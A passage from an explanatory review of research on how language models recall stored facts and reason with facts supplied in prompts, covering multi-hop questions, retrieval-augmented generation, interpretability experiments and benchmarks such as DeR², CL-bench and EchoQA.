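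Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and the much older GPT-4 scored 9.7% and 3.9%. All the models scored at or near chance on four-hop questions.

The scores for Gemini and Opus come from prompts that ended with the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler. Without filler, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Opus's to 17% and 5%. Because Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning couldn't be switched off, Greenblatt supplied the start of its answer and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. Greenblatt estimates that there is a little under a 10% chance that hidden reasoning greatly inflated Gemini's results.

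The models did much better when they could recall the facts independently. In 2023, the researcher Leo Gao predicted that future models would still struggle to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died without writing out steps. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 got this right in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question asked for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The sum is 82, so the answer is lead. Gemini got it right 80% of the time with filler, and Opus 4.5 never did.

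On a larger set of such questions, Opus 4.5 gave the right sum 85.7% of the time but the right element just 7.3%. Gemini scored 89.0% on sums and 36.0% on elements. A model can look up both numbers at the same time to add them, but naming the element requires another lookup after the sum. Wang and colleagues' small transformer also did better on comparisons than on chains. Opus 4.5 and Gemini usually added two recalled numbers correctly, which is harder than checking whether one is even, so the failures Allen-Zhu and Li found are not universal.

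Greenblatt also gave Opus 4.5 the facts in the prompt, as a table of possible inputs and answers for each step, such as years and Nobel laureates. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop ones. When it had to recall the facts from its weights, it did worse than Opus 4, which answered only 31% of two-hop questions correctly.

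Greenblatt points out that tables make the task easier because the model can match entries without knowing the facts. The result is still strong evidence that knowing facts well is not enough to reason with them, since Opus 4.5 knew nearly all the facts and yet followed the chains far better when it could read them. This is consistent with the precomputation argument, which implies an advantage only where training has related the facts to each other, because Tesla's age has little to do with the periodic table.

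### Writing as an aid to recall

Written steps also help with questions that need only one fact. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models whose reasoning they could switch on and off: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. They used 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Most of these questions ask for a single fact.

They drew up to 100 answers to each question and measured how often at least one was correct. Reasoning raised this rate for every model on both question sets, nearly doubling it in some cases. It therefore helped the models recall facts that they rarely or never produced without it, even in many attempts. Questions labelled as needing several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few of them for a precise comparison.

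Part of the benefit did not depend on what the model wrote. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Like Greenblatt's filler, the repeated sentence seems to let the model do more computation. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit increased until the repeated text reached about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

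The content of the reasoning helped too. Flash named the wrong person as the tenth king of Nepal when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. To test this, the researchers collected the facts from the model's written reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with reasoning switched off. The model did considerably better than with meaningless text of similar length. A model that writes down facts it recalls easily can use them as contextual knowledge to reach a fact it otherwise couldn't.

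False facts have the opposite effect. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only true facts led to a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Some of this difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained in comparisons of several attempts at the same question.

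Davidson and colleagues, by contrast, found that more reasoning effort hardly improved the ability of the frontier models they tested to produce facts. The two findings may be compatible, since the stronger models in Gekhman and colleagues' tests gained less from reasoning than the weaker ones.

Developers can train models to recall facts better through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training program rewards the good ones. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded GPT-OSS-20B for correct closed-book answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on unseen questions from the same set, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. On the harder SimpleQA, it rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance.

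The model's reasoning became slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, but Ma and Hewitt saw no consistent improvement in its quality. Often the model just named the right answer sooner. Its success is therefore better evidence of access to stored facts than of deeper reasoning from them.

Training on trivia might also teach a model new facts. To try to rule this out, Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, trained two Qwen3 models on questions the models couldn't answer, about facts whose two names never appeared together in a large collection of web text. They then tested the models on questions about different kinds of fact. The names in these facts often appeared together, but the models had failed to answer the questions in three attempts. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on these questions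 from zero to 10.1% for the model with 8 billion weights and 7.05% for the one with 30 billion. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same material reached less than 1%.

The starting score is zero because of how the researchers chose the questions, so ordinary fine-tuning is the fairer comparison. Even so, the models evidently had some facts in their weights that they couldn't recall before. They still couldn't recall about nine in ten of these frequently mentioned facts, so frequency doesn't guarantee even recall.

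Zhang and colleagues describe the skill as navigation. When asked what medical code 57.95 stands for, a reasoning model recalled the chapter, then the range of codes, then the procedure. When they told DeepSeek-V3 to work through such a hierarchy, its accuracy on a test of medical codes rose from 54.1% to 71.7%. The paired reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, improved only from 77.8% to 79.2%, presumably because it already worked this way. However, the test was multiple choice, so a model could sometimes eliminate wrong options by recalling the right chapter, without recalling the code itself.

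### What comes with frequency

Counts like those of Merullo and colleagues can't separate the effect of frequency from the effects of what usually accompanies it, such as varied wording and worked inferences. Davidson and colleagues' test has the same problem, because the facts differ in how easily they can be guessed as well as in web coverage. A closing price is usually close to the previous day's, and a reader of sports news can often estimate a score, but last week's lottery numbers don't help predict this week's.

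Without written steps, GPT-4 identified the older of two people with Wikipedia biographies 81.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 71.1% for pairs born between 1900 and 1950, and to 52.3% for pairs born between 1900 and 1910. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that this reflects the amount of relevant training data. But GPT-4 may have only appeared to reason with birth dates. It may have relied throughout on a vague idea of when each person lived, which is enough to order people from different centuries, while ordering people born in the same decade requires actual dates.

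Greenblatt tested models on a new set of two-hop questions about better-known facts. Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%. The new set also left out several kinds of question, including those about award winners, so neither change can be attributed only to how well known the facts are.

In one experiment with invented biographies, Allen-Zhu and Li gave only some people several varied ones. The model also became much better at answering questions about people who had just one. A model's ability to recall a fact therefore depends partly on how the training data present other facts of the same kind. In another experiment, they mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning. The model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with a single biography per person.

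Allen-Zhu and Li's question about even months comes closest to isolating the effect of worked inferences. The biographies stayed the same, so the model's exposure to each test person's birth date did too. Only the number of other people available for the practice questions changed. As that number grew from 2,500 to 50,000, immediate accuracy on the test people rose from 60.4% to 95.3%. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding about the ratio of inferred to basic facts.

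This kind of practice hardly helped with the 100 majors. A model can probably reason immediately from facts it has seen often only when its training text already draws many conclusions of the same kind and there are few possibilities to learn. For other questions, even a model that knows the facts well has to write them down first.

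## What happens inside the model

A model's answer doesn't always show whether a fact came from the weights or the prompt, because retrieval systems often search collections that overlap with the model's training data, as *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out. Researchers therefore try to trace the model's computation.

After each layer, a model represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. Probing means training a simple classifier to read information from hidden states, as Allen-Zhu and Li did for the employers of their invented people. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To test whether it does, researchers intervene by changing a hidden state and checking whether the answer changes, as Merullo and colleagues did when they edited the representation of Miles Davis.

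Two findings seem to support the claim that models only restate what they read. In one, models took answers from a passage and made little use of their stored knowledge. In the other, models built an internal map from their prompt but couldn't use it for a new task.

### Reading the answer from a passage

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, asked two models, Llama 2 (7 billion weights) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion), to complete 1,209 short factual prompts such as "Eavan Boland was born in". In one condition the prompt stood alone, and in the other it followed five short passages that GPT-4 had written about the subject. Exactly one of the passages contained the answer (here, "Dublin").

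They first used causal tracing, which takes three runs. The first is a normal run, in which the researchers record the hidden states. In the second, they add noise to part of the prompt so that the model loses the answer. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one of the recorded states. The indirect effect of that state is

IE = *P*(answer, with noise and the state restored) − *P*(answer, with noise only)

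A large effect means the state carries information the answer depends on. Without passages, the feed-forward layers had a large effect at the last token of the subject's name, which earlier research had identified as a main site of factual recall. In Llama 2, the average effect there fell from 0.2 without passages to 0.0375 with them, and Phi-2 showed a similar fall. This part of the study used only 50 prompts.

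Wadhwa and colleagues also studied attention to the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. They measured how much other tokens contributed to that token and used attention knockout, which blocks the path between two tokens by setting their attention score to minus infinity.

| Measurement | Llama 2 | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the question's subject, no passages | 9.0 | 72.6 |
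| Contribution of the question's subject, with passages | 5.6 | 10.7 |
| Contribution of the answer word in the passage | 7.1 | 20.9 |
| Fall in the answer's probability after blocking the subject, no passages | 95% | Almost 60% |
| Fall after blocking the subject, with passages | Under 5% | Under 5% |
| Fall after blocking the answer word in the passage | 20% | 25% |

The models needed the subject's name to recall the fact when they had no passage, but mostly read the answer from the text when they had one. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), a short companion paper by the same team, reports that the indirect effect fell by a factor of about 10 for Llama 2 and 35 for Phi-2, instead of about five. It also attributes the 20% and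 25% drops to blocking the subject when there are no passages.

The comparison also isn't fully matched. In the causal tracing, the researchers added noise to the passages as well as the subject, so restoring a state at the subject had to make up for more noise. The prompt with passages also included an instruction to use the context "and not prior knowledge", which is what the models did.

Blocking the answer word removed at most a quarter of the answer's probability, so the models had some other route to it, possibly memory. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) found something similar with a fact that no model could have memorised, the name of the user's dog. In a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, blocking attention to the name removed 59% of the benefit of having the fact in the prompt, and only when the block covered the last five layers. Otherwise the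 information still got through by way of other tokens that had already picked up the name.

### The stored fact is still there

A passage overrides a stored fact without erasing it. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, showed this with steering vectors, lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's hidden states to push it towards some behaviour. They wrote pairs of sentences that contained the same wrong answer. In one sentence, the answer was part of a relevant claim, for example that Elkhorn Ridge (which is in Antarctica) is in the Americas. The other sentence used the same word but was about something else. Their steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states for the two kinds of sentence.

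When a relevant passage gave a wrong answer, the models almost always copied it. Steering them toward recall, by adding 30 times the vector at the wrong answer's tokens, brought back the stored answer for 66% of PopQA questions in Gemma 2 2B, about 74% in T5Gemma 2B and 25% in a smaller OLMo 2 model. This worked at only one place in the prompt and made the text noticeably less fluent. Steering models from recall to copying took only three times the vector, worked at several places and hardly affected fluency. Copying is therefore easier to induce than recall, at least in small models with a prompt that tells them to copy the answer if the text contains one.

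An instruction to answer only from the supplied text can change the result completely. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), a model answered 83.7% of a set of questions correctly without documents. When it was given three true but irrelevant passages and told to answer only from them, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports that its first analysis wrongly suggested that supplying the correct facts made answers to four-hop questions worse, because only the runs with facts had included an instruction to use nothing else. When both conditions included that instruction, the score (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.21 with the facts and at most 0.06 without them.

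### How documents shift the hidden state

In *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, Yeh and Li (2026) tested larger models (Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 17B and Qwen3-Next 80B) with documents from a real search. They used four sets of questions and placed one document before each question. The document was either relevant (it contained or supported the answer), distracting (it was on a similar topic but didn't help) or random (it came from the search results for another question). They then compared the hidden state of the last prompt token with and without the document.

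Random documents changed this state far more than relevant ones did, and the more it changed, the more likely the model was to decline to answer. Relevant documents left the state close to where it had been, even though they contain new information.

The effect of random documents came mostly from the later training that teaches models to follow instructions. The table shows Gemma's results on TriviaQA questions it could answer without a document.

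| Document | Pretrained model: correct | Pretrained model: declined | Instruction-tuned model: correct | Instruction-tuned model: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 92.4% | 3.4% | 90.4% | 3.1% |
| Distracting | 79.5% | 4.7% | 8.5% | 61.8% |
| Random | 89.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% | 97.6% |

The pretrained model answered from its weights when the document was useless, but after instruction tuning it almost never did. This somewhat supports the idea that training rewards encourage models to stay close to their sources, although it concerns when a model answers at all, not how deeply it reasons. The harm mostly disappeared if at least one document was relevant. With one relevant and three random documents, the instruction-tuned Gemma still answered 87.7% of these questions correctly.

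Yeh and Li also tracked the hidden states across layers. In Llama 4, the states for random documents had separated from the others by layer 23. Those for relevant and distracting documents stayed mixed until about layer 35 and never fully separated. In the last layers, the states for relevant documents moved back towards the state produced without a document. Yeh and Li conclude that late layers increasingly rely on the model's own knowledge and that relevant documents often have too little influence when questions are hard.

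Yeh and Li's accuracy figures make this doubtful. With a relevant document, the instruction-tuned Gemma correctly answered 65.2% of the hard TriviaQA questions, defined as those it got wrong without a document, so a small shift in the hidden state can accompany a large change in the answers. The states may differ mainly by whether the model is about to answer or decline. The model usually answers both with a relevant document and with none, so its states in those two cases could look alike even when the answers differ. The plots also show only the two directions in which the states vary most, and the difference between answering with one name and answering with another could lie in other directions.

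### Copying and inference

Copying is the right strategy when the passage states the answer, as it did for every question Wadhwa and colleagues asked. Recalling the same fact from the weights would involve no deeper reasoning. The results therefore show where the models got a fact, but not what they could have inferred from it.

Mechanisms for copying can also be part of an inference. The best-known one, the induction circuit, finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Guo and colleagues describe two-hop reasoning over a prompt as a more general version of this task, in which the model finds that B follows A, then finds what follows B. An attention pattern that looks like copying may therefore be one step in a chain of reasoning.

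In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) measured how well models chain facts together without writing out their reasoning. Each question combined up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, such as "What is the birth year of the director of *Jaws*?" To test reasoning with facts given in the prompt, they gave every entity an invented name and added 16 other chains with the same relations, so a model had to follow the right chain from its start. To test reasoning with facts from memory, they used only questions for which the model knew each fact.

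DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models correctly answered 100% of two-hop questions when the facts were in the prompt, but only 37–64% from memory. With the facts in the prompt, they still answered at least 94% of three-hop questions, but at six hops the best of the three scored 29%. From memory, none answered more than 12% of four-hop questions.

When the prompt gave the facts with their real names, so that the models could draw on both the prompt and their stored knowledge, accuracy at six hops rose to between 36% and 71%, much higher than with either source alone. These models evidently did more than copy from the prompt, and stored knowledge helped them do so.

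### A map of sixteen words

Copying is less useful when the prompt never states the relevant structure. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, arranged 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. They then took a random walk, moving at each step to the word above, below, left or right. They gave the resulting sequence to Llama 3.1 8B without mentioning the grid, and the model had to predict a word next to the current one on the grid.

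After enough steps, the model's predictions became accurate. Its hidden states also rearranged themselves. When Park and colleagues averaged the states for each word in a late layer and plotted them in two dimensions, the words formed a recognisable grid. They measured this with the Dirichlet energy,

*E* = Σ *Aᵢⱼ* ‖*hᵢ* − *hⱼ*‖²

where *hᵢ* is the average state for word *i*, and *Aᵢⱼ* is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours on the grid and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbours have similar states. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it to predict.

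In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) asked whether models can use such a map for anything else. They tested OLMo 2 13B and three sizes of Gemma 3 on grids and on words arranged in a line.

The researchers first changed only where the walk appeared. The models reliably continued it with a valid word when it was the beginning of their own response, but often failed when it was in the user's message with an instruction to predict the next word. The models' hidden states reflected the grid equally well in both cases.

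In the second, harder test, the model received the walk, then examples of a rule that maps each word to the word one or two places below it. If a column reads "apple", "sand", "lamp" from the top, the two-step rule maps "apple" to "lamp". The model then had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid, accuracy was about 40% for both rules.

Even that may overstate how much the models used the map. Under the one-step rule, a model that picked a random neighbour from the walk would be right 33.3% of the time. Under the two-step rule, the six examples and the question contain 13 of the 16 words, once each, so a model that guessed among the other three would also be right a third of the time.

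To check whether the rule or the map caused the failure, Lepori and colleagues ran a control in which the prompt listed each word with its coordinates. Accuracy rose substantially, to over 75% for some models on the four-by-four grid. The models could learn the rule from the examples, but they had trouble getting the positions from the walk into a usable form. The words' hidden states were also arranged less like a grid in the rule examples than in the walk.

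Four reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5) did better, but mainly when the words formed a line. Their accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models applied the rule almost perfectly when given the coordinates. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size. Telling models the size of the grid helped but did not make them reliable. Limiting written reasoning to 128 tokens often made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, while switching it off sometimes made Flash much better.

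### Whether the map does anything

The model may never have used the map to make its predictions. Andy Arditi argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) that a model can continue a walk just by copying. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the two are neighbours, so predicting "bird" after "apple" is always valid. Disabling the four attention heads most involved in this kind of copying lowered Llama's accuracy from about 90% to 60%, and disabling the top 32 lowered it to about 40%. Disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85%.

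Arditi also proposes an explanation for the grid. Some attention heads add information about the previous token to the current one, and in a walk the previous token is always a neighbour. Arditi took 16 random lists of numbers and added to each the average of its neighbours' lists. This one step produced a grid in the plot. In Llama, disabling the heads that look at the previous token destroyed the grid. If this is right, the map is a by-product of copying, and it is less surprising that models can't use it elsewhere. The explanation doesn't account for why the grid appears only after a long walk.

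In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that copying and structure both contribute to a model's predictions. They mixed walks on a grid with walks on a ring of the same words, and found both shapes in Llama's hidden states, in separate directions. Replacing the final state of a ring prompt with that of a grid prompt shifted the predictions towards the grid, even for links absent from the ring prompt. But the grid prompt could have contained those links, so the shift may still have come from copying. Adding the average difference between grid and ring states recovered about 45% of the difference in predictions, while adding random directions had almost no effect, which is better evidence that structure plays a part.

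In the most useful follow-up, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 worked demonstrations before the test, each with its own walk, rule examples and answer. The words changed places every time, so the model couldn't copy the answer from a demonstration. Accuracy improved in all nine models tested. Lepori and colleagues had found little benefit from three demonstrations with the words in fixed positions.

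Probes could read the grid equally well with and without demonstrations, so the demonstrations hadn't improved the models' map of it, but they had moved the map into different directions in the hidden states. Compared with erasing random directions, erasing the map harmed predictions more when there were demonstrations. The models could therefore use the map once the prompt had shown them how.

Failing to use a map of arbitrary words is quite different from failing to use a retrieved sentence, because a retrieved document usually states its facts outright, in words whose meanings the model learned in training. In the walk, the model has to infer every position from hundreds of words whose ordinary meanings don't help. Lepori and colleagues' control, which gives each word's coordinates in the prompt, is closer to retrieval, and models did much better on it.

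The grid experiments bear more directly on Lee's argument that models can't build implicit knowledge from what they read. Llama built something like implicit knowledge from a prompt, but similar models could barely use theirs without demonstrations. This partly supports Lee, but nobody has trained these models on the same walks and tested them on the same rules. Small transformers have used a geometric map in their weights to find paths, but only after training on many path-finding questions.

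## Tests that supply new knowledge in the prompt

The grid experiments tested whether models could use an internal map of something the prompt didn't describe. Several benchmarks instead test whether models can apply what they read in manuals, legal codes and theoretical papers, most of which they are unlikely to have learned in training. The researchers put the material in the prompt or in a small folder of files, which rules out many of the failures that occur when a model searches the live web.

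Most of the scores are low, but they depend partly on how the researchers chose and graded the questions and on how long the prompts were. Low scores alone therefore don't show that models fail to reason about what they read.

### One question under four conditions

Researchers at ByteDance's AI research group, Seed, and the non-profit research community M-A-P built a benchmark called DeR² from theoretical papers published between 2023 and 2025 (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*). Doctoral students turned the main result of each paper into a short-answer question, such as how the running time of a certain learning algorithm grows. They also listed the concepts needed to answer it (definitions, theorems and formulas) and wrote out the steps from those concepts to the answer.

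The students started from the paper's references and found at least one relevant document for each concept. They then added distractors, documents on the same topic that contain none of the concepts. No document contains the answer. Each question comes with 6.5 documents on average.

Ying and colleagues tested 14 models on the questions under four conditions. The table shows six of the models, with scores out of 100.

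| Model | Question alone | With the concepts | With relevant documents | With distractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 81.4 | 66.9 | 57.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.2 | 74.1 | 59.1 | 45.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 55.9 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

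Relevant documents helped every model, by seven points on average, and the list of concepts helped much more. With distractors added, 12 of the 14 models did worse than with no documents, and only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash still benefited.

Ying and colleagues think that a model given documents often abandons a workable line of reasoning from its own knowledge, then fails to build a new one from what it reads. This is possible, but the instructions also differed between conditions. When the model got only the question, the prompt told it to solve the problem. When it also got documents, it had to list the files, open them one at a time with a tool, cite them and avoid guessing. It could therefore lose points by opening the wrong files or by not committing to an answer.

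The two conditions with documents had the same instructions, and adding distractors lowered the average score by almost 12 points. DeR² is therefore good evidence that distractors harmed most of these models, but weaker evidence that documents displace reasoning that draws on the weights.

### Naming a concept without using it

Models also failed when the prompt supplied the right concepts. One question was how many equations a method called the lifted formulation produces for three particular orderings of the numbers 1 to 4. The prompt described the method, and DeepSeek-V3.1 mentioned it by name but then made up a shortcut. It counted the places in the three orderings where a larger number comes just before a smaller one, and gave the total, 4, instead of the correct answer, 7.

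This is the clearest case in DeR² of a model restating something without being able to use it. It is hard to tell how common such cases are, because Ying and colleagues' error labels don't separate them from other faults in reasoning. But another measure suggests that the models often failed at an earlier stage. Ying and colleagues had a language model check which of the necessary concepts appeared in the written reasoning of five of the models. When the models were given the list of concepts, 69% appeared, compared with 28% when they were given the relevant documents, the same as with the question alone.

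If this measure is right, the models took almost none of the missing concepts from the documents, so they had little new to reason with. The measure probably misses something, because the same five models scored over six points higher with relevant documents than without. Still, the result suggests that extracting the concepts was a large part of the difficulty.

The lists also contained some of the reasoning. For the question about the learning algorithm, the six concepts describe the algorithm's main steps in order, ending with the search that determines its running time. The large benefit of such lists fits Liu and colleagues' argument that a text helps most when it contains intermediate results.

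### How DeR² chose questions and cut documents

The students tested each question on a model without internet access, such as DeepSeek-R1. They accepted the question only if the model failed all three attempts without the concepts and succeeded on one or two of three attempts with them. This rule builds in a gap between the two conditions, at least for similar models, so the 20-point benefit of the concepts partly reflects the choice of questions.

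The rule can't explain why documents with distractors lowered scores, since it selected against questions that models could answer without documents. But there was an exception. If the model was right every time with the concepts, the students could still keep the question if the model failed at least twice with the full set of documents. Those questions are in the benchmark because a model had trouble with the documents. Ying and colleagues discouraged using this exception for sets of more than three documents, and it isn't clear how many questions were added this way.

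Given this selection, an average of 55.9 without documents looks surprisingly high. One reason may be that many of the tested models are newer than those the students used. Another is that the grader could give a quarter of a point for a fundamentally wrong answer and half a point for one that captures the core idea but has noticeable errors. So the average doesn't mean that the models solved 56% of the questions.

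Shortening long texts is a more serious problem. Some models couldn't take in the full documents, so Ying and colleagues cut any text of more than 30,000 characters to its first and last 15,000. That leaves only about 5,000 words, and the derivations in a theoretical paper are often in the middle.

In one failure they describe in detail, Gemini 3 Pro had to find a formula for a black hole in an unusual theory of gravity. It noted that the derivation was missing from the text and inferred the formula from a later section. Its answer was the solution for empty space, while the expected answer had an extra term for electric charge. The question mentioned a "matter field" without saying it was electromagnetic, so the model's reasoning was probably not the only cause of the error.

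These cuts affected documents but not lists of concepts, and may account for much of the gap between those two conditions. They probably don't explain the harm from distractors. The models opened one document at a time, so the relevant documents should have had the same cuts with or without distractors.

### Learning a manual from scratch

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, put more varied material in the prompt. Their benchmark, CL-bench, has 1,899 tasks based on 500 texts. Experts invented some of the texts, such as the legal system of a fictional country, altered real material to produce others, and took the rest from obscure or very recent sources. The prompts average about 10,000 tokens, and the longest has 65,000. GPT-5.1 solved only 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks without the texts, so the models could solve few of the tasks with what they already knew.

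With the texts, GPT-5.1 solved 23.7% of the tasks, the best result at publication. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 21.1% and GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%. The ten models tested averaged 17.2%.

In one task, the text is a programming manual for an invented fleet of delivery drones. A user wants to send hazardous material to Sector 4 with drone D-998 in gusting wind, and tells the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that doesn't exist. The model has to refuse the bypass and write a safe series of commands using the manual's functions. Gemini 3 Pro refused the bypass, but it left out the airspace clearance request that the manual requires and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination. It failed the task because it met only two of the four requirements.

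The model could easily check whether the function existed, because the user had named it. Noticing that a rule applied was harder, as it was with the Skarrow packing list, because the user wanted to skip checks such as airspace clearance.

A model gets credit for a task only if it meets every requirement, and tasks have about 17 requirements on average. If the requirements were independent of one another, a model that met 92% of them would solve about a quarter of the tasks (0.92¹⁷ ≈ 0.24). Failures probably cluster, so a model with that score likely meets fewer than 92% of the requirements. But GPT-5.1's score of 23.7% doesn't mean that it misunderstood three-quarters of the texts. GPT-5.2, for example, correctly calculated the angle at which an electron entered a magnetic field, but failed the task because it didn't justify the direction it had assumed for the field or state the units of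 the positions.

Dou and colleagues sorted the errors in failed responses. A response can have several errors, so the rows in this table add up to more than 100%.

| Model | Ignored something in the text | Misused something in the text | Wrong format | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.3% | 61.5% | 35.3% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56.0% | 66.0% | 40.3% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.3% | 65.9% | 34.1% | 0.3% |
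| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66.1% | 60.0% | 38.4% | 1.2% |

Models that solved more tasks tended to ignore less of the text, but they misused it about as often as the others. Misuse is closer to what critics mean by shallow reasoning. Wrong formats are weak evidence of whether a model understood its material.

Scores depended as much on the kind of task as on the model. All ten models solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying written laws and regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved over 40%. They did much worse at giving legal advice, which requires judging a complicated situation. They also did worse at tasks that involved finding patterns in data or working within simulations, solving 11.8% of them on average. The text in those tasks doesn't state the rule, so the model has to work it out.

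Longer reasoning helped only modestly. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its score from 21.2% to 23.7%. Kimi K2 gained 5.7 points when it could reason before answering, the largest improvement of any model, while a few models gained nothing. Written reasoning would probably have helped more if these tasks were hard mainly because they need many steps.

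Dou and colleagues did not test people, so there is no human score for comparison. The grader was GPT-5.1 itself, but its judgments agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time.

All ten models date from 2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. Wizwand's *Context Learning Task-Solving on CL-Bench*, a page that collects benchmark scores, lists a May 2026 score of 10.4% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small model. The same model scored 15.8% with an added method called ContextGuard.

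*CLBench-V*, a related 2026 benchmark that includes images, reports a best overall score of only 0.28 among six recent models. The model that learned new knowledge best was not the best at applying it, which suggests that these are partly separate skills. Neither result shows how the strongest current models would do on the original tasks.

### Combining a supplied fact with a stored one

Many practical questions require one fact from a document and another from the model's training. Cheng, Pan and colleagues tested this combination in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024), using a benchmark called EchoQA. They first checked that a model had learned a fact, for example that the Earth is spherical. They then supplied a new fact, such as that an invented character named Z-man was born on Earth, and asked for the shape of the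 planet where Z-man was born.

The questions were multiple-choice and included the option "unknown". The models could reason in writing. The table shows how often they chose "unknown" on questions about invented organisms.

| Model | No facts in the prompt | New fact only | New fact, with a warning that it isn't sufficient | Both facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.5% | 59.9% | 26.9% | 8.1% |
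| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.9% | 62.7% | 23.9% | 0.1% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 40.3% | 81.3% | 73.6% | 28.6% |
| o1 | 65.8% | 46.1% | 35.4% | 20.6% |

All of these models except o1 answered "unknown" more often when the prompt included a useful new fact than when it gave no information. That isn't necessarily a failure, because "unknown" is a sensible answer to a question about an organism that nobody has described. Without any facts, the models sometimes guessed an organism's properties from its name.

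It is more useful to compare prompts containing only the new fact with prompts containing both facts. The model already knew the other fact, so the only difference was whether that fact was also in the prompt. Adding it reduced how often GPT-4o chose "unknown" from 59.9% to 8.1%, and all the models answered much more accurately. These models were good at combining two facts from the prompt, but poor at combining one from the prompt with one from their weights.

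We would expect the opposite result if facts in the weights were easier to reason with than facts in the prompt. But putting the stored fact in the prompt also showed which of the model's many stored facts was relevant, and this may explain part of the improvement.

Much of the problem seems to be that models defer to the text. Even the neutral instruction told them to combine the information with their own knowledge, but a warning that the information wasn't sufficient had a much larger effect. Cheng and colleagues also paired irrelevant text with questions that the models could answer unaided. GPT-4o chose "unknown" for 50.4% of these questions, but for only 0.5% when it first had to write down what it knew about the question. Yeh and Li saw instruction-tuned models similarly decline to answer when a document was useless.

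The habit was also weaker in o1, the only model tested that its developer had trained to reason at length. Under the neutral instruction, o1 chose "unknown" for 6.1% of the questions with irrelevant text. All of these models are from 2024, so the rates are out of date. The difference between the last column and the others is the finding that most needs repeating with newer models.

### Padding a prompt with nothing

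In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompt length alone lowers scores, using short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming. They split each problem into the evidence, such as the values of 50 variables, and the question, such as what three of them add up to, and put up to 30,000 tokens of padding between the two. The evidence stayed in one piece at the start of the prompt, where models find information most easily.

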